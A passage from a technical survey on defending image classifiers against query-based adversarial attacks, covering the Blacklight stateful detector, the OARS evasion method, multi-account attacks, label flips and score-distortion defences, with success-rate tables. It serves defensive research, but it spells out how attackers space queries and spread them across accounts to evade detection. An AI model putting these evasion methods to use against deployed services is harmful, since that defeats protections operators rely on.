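1. It rounds each colour value to a coarse scale with steps of 50 out of 255.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and computes a hash of every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet), using a secret random number called a salt.
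3. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. It flags a query if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any one earlier query.

The fingerprint is a kind of input-keyed choice, since the same image always gives the same hashes and nobody without the salt can predict them. In the tests, Blacklight detected every attack and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. It detected HopSkipJumpAttack after an average of 6 queries on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

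Blacklight compares each query with those from all customers, which answers Guo and colleagues' objection about attackers with many accounts. An earlier detector kept a separate record for each account. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated it on CIFAR-10 in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, using an average of 21 accounts for HopSkipJumpAttack and 3 for SurFree, a newer attack that searches for good directions without estimating a gradient.

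A shared record grows quickly, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing it about once a day and changing the salt at the same time. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset, but the fastest attack Li and colleagues tried would then take about three years.

Guo and colleagues also objected that honest users may send similar pictures. For instance, a detector that checks only similarity can mistake stills from a security camera for an attack. Blacklight's low false-alarm rate on ordinary test images doesn't resolve this objection, because those images are mostly unrelated photographs.

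### Attacks that keep their queries apart

An attacker learns from a rejection that two queries were too similar. Feng and colleagues use this in a method called OARS. The attacker first runs a binary search to find the smallest spacing between queries at which the system rejects few of them, then carries out an ordinary attack with that spacing and replaces any query the system still rejects. The table gives results for hard-label attacks on Blacklight, all of which had a success rate of 0% without OARS.

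| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10: success | Average queries | ImageNet: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack (targeted) | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

The query averages cover successful attacks only. At the prices of commercial services, the extra queries cost at most about $18 per image.

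Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. They also combined Blacklight with PIHA, a detector that fingerprints images differently. OARS attacks succeeded against the pair 63% to 95% of the time, because an attacker can treat two detectors as one stricter detector.

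Newer detectors do better against OARS. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that its detector caught six OARS attacks within about three queries on average and reduced their success to 0%. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, use a looser test of similarity, then check how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern not found with a camera's stills. On sequences that mixed honest and attack queries, their method found all the attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing detector. They also report that OARS doesn't defeat it. Both detectors are newer than OARS, so attackers have had less time to design methods against them.

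### How detection and fixed flips affect each other

No published test seems to combine stateful detection with an input-keyed choice, so what follows is reasoning from how each one works.

One benefit is fewer false alarms. Blacklight rejects a popular photograph when a second customer uploads it, because the fingerprints match completely. If exact repeats reveal nothing new, the operator can safely exempt them and look only for near-copies.

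Detection also limits how closely an attacker can space the samples. In the published settings for CIFAR-10, OARS searches for a HopSkipJumpAttack step length between 1 and 2, thousands of times the usual 0.0003. A step of length 1 changes each colour value by about 5 levels out of 255. This pushes at least one value across a rounding edge in roughly four out of five of Blacklight's 20-value runs, which explains how the attack evades detection. But steps this large rule out tricks that rely on very close samples, such as keeping a whole batch inside one cell where all inputs share a flip. The last digit of the parity sum also varies much more between samples that far apart.

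An attacker can still keep the parity digit constant, however far apart the samples are. An attack on the edge of the flagged band may also still work. A random step of length 1 moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.018 directly towards or away from the boundary, so many widely spaced samples could still be close to the edge.

The two defences conflict if the operator uses the stateful detector to choose which labels to flip. PredCoin's detector depends only on the image, so an exact repeat is flagged both times or neither time. A stateful detector may pass an image the first time and flag it the second time because it matches the earlier query. The answer then changes for about half of the images, even though the flip is fixed. Feng and colleagues point out a similar problem with giving random labels to queries that a stateful detector flags, since sending the same picture twice could produce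 a "free" adversarial example with no change to the picture. An operator can avoid this by rejecting similar queries and using only PredCoin's detector to choose which labels to flip, or by storing the first answer and returning it for every exact repeat.

PredCoin's detector could also support a query limit. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier defence that uses much the same signal, flagging accounts whose queries often have nearly equal top two scores. Suppose an operator suspends any account with ten flagged queries among its last hundred. If the detector wrongly flags 2.16% of ordinary images, as it did on CIFAR-10, an honest customer who sends a hundred photographs has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching ten flags. Ten rounds of HopSkipJumpAttack at the edge of the band would take about 6,750 sample directions, roughly half of them flagged, so the attacker would need about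 375 accounts.

The limit works less well elsewhere. An attack with only 150 queries would need fewer than 20 accounts. On ImageNet, where PredCoin flags at least 12.6% of ordinary photographs, the operator would have to set the limit far higher to avoid suspending honest customers.

### Distorting the scores as well

If a service returns scores and reports the second-ranked label for a flagged image, it must also swap the top two scores, or the customer will see that the label is false. The swap hides which label the model ranks first but doesn't change the gap between the two scores. That gap shrinks to zero at the decision boundary, so an attacker can ignore the labels and look for changes to the image that make the gap smaller.

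*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* offers a deterministic way to disguise the gap. Its simplest version divides the possible gaps into intervals of width τ and reverses the order within each one. A true gap m becomes

2⌊m/τ⌋τ + τ − m,

where ⌊m/τ⌋ is m/τ rounded down. With the published value τ = 6, a gap of 5 becomes 1 and a gap of 1 becomes 5. An attacker who moves the image towards the boundary therefore sees the gap grow and turns back. The top label stays the same.

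Attackers can adapt by looking for changes that increase the gap instead. A second version with a smooth wave was meant to prevent this, but Fu and colleagues weakened it with their alternating attack. The table compares both versions with their Dashed Line Defense, which reports either a high or a low gap. The figures are the share of initially correct ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 still labelled correctly after 2,500 queries of Square Attack.

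| Defence | Ordinary attack | Attack that alternates directions | Attack that sometimes accepts a worse image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Reversed intervals | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| Smooth wave | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result, at 60.9%. But the attack that produced this figure is weak, since it fails on 58.1% of images even without a defence. A better attack designed for this defence might well lower that figure.

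*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* argued in 2022 that hard-label attacks, which its defence doesn't stop, are a limited threat because they need thousands of queries. That argument no longer holds because of newer attacks. An input-keyed label flip would add some protection against them, and the paper's score distortion would hide the gap size that the flip leaves visible. Both defences are deterministic, so repeating an identical query would still return the same answer.

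Combining score distortion with label flips would give some users wrong labels with high stated confidence, because the distortion can widen the gap between the top scores on a near-tied image whose label has been flipped. With reversed intervals, a near-tie becomes a gap of almost 6, which corresponds to about 99.8% confidence if only two labels are plausible. With Dashed Line Defense at its published settings, the gap would be about 1.8, or 86% confidence. The full version of *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* also adjusts the scores to keep the confidence realistic, but it assumes that the label is the model's own. No source appears to have tested score distortion together with label flips.

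The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for score distortion combined with adversarial training, after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, using the reversed intervals.

| Largest change allowed | Score distortion alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 80.59% | 67.44% | 80.13% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 92.63% | 78.97% | 84.31% |
| ℓ2 2.5 | 63.46% | 25.19% | 73.72% |

Adding adversarial training helped only against the largest changes. It lowered accuracy against smaller ones because the adversarially trained model classified only 87.02% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94.84% for the model without it.

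### When one defence weakens another

Most research on combined defences concerns protection against several different threats. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such combinations, distinguishes conflicts between two defences from side effects of one defence on a threat it wasn't designed for. One such side effect is that adversarial training can make it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. An operator who adds adversarial training to protect the labels may then also need a defence such as MemGuard.

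According to *Landseer* (2026), recent work has combined at most two defences, and no existing system lets operators combine several with tested guarantees.

The largest of these comparisons, *Defenses at Odds* (2026), trained language models with one defence and then another, in 144 ordered combinations covering safety, privacy and fairness. The second defence could preserve, strengthen or weaken the first, and the effect varied with the order and the model. In some cases the second defence achieved its own goal but undid part of the earlier protection. The paper gives evidence that the second round of training can reverse internal changes that the first defence relied on. Each combination was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

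An input-keyed flip can't cause that kind of damage, because it doesn't change the model's weights. But PredCoin's detector learns what ordinary confidences look like for one model, and any later training can change them. An operator who combines PredCoin with adversarial training should therefore finish training the classifier first, then train the detector on its outputs and choose a new threshold γ, and repeat those last two steps whenever the classifier changes.
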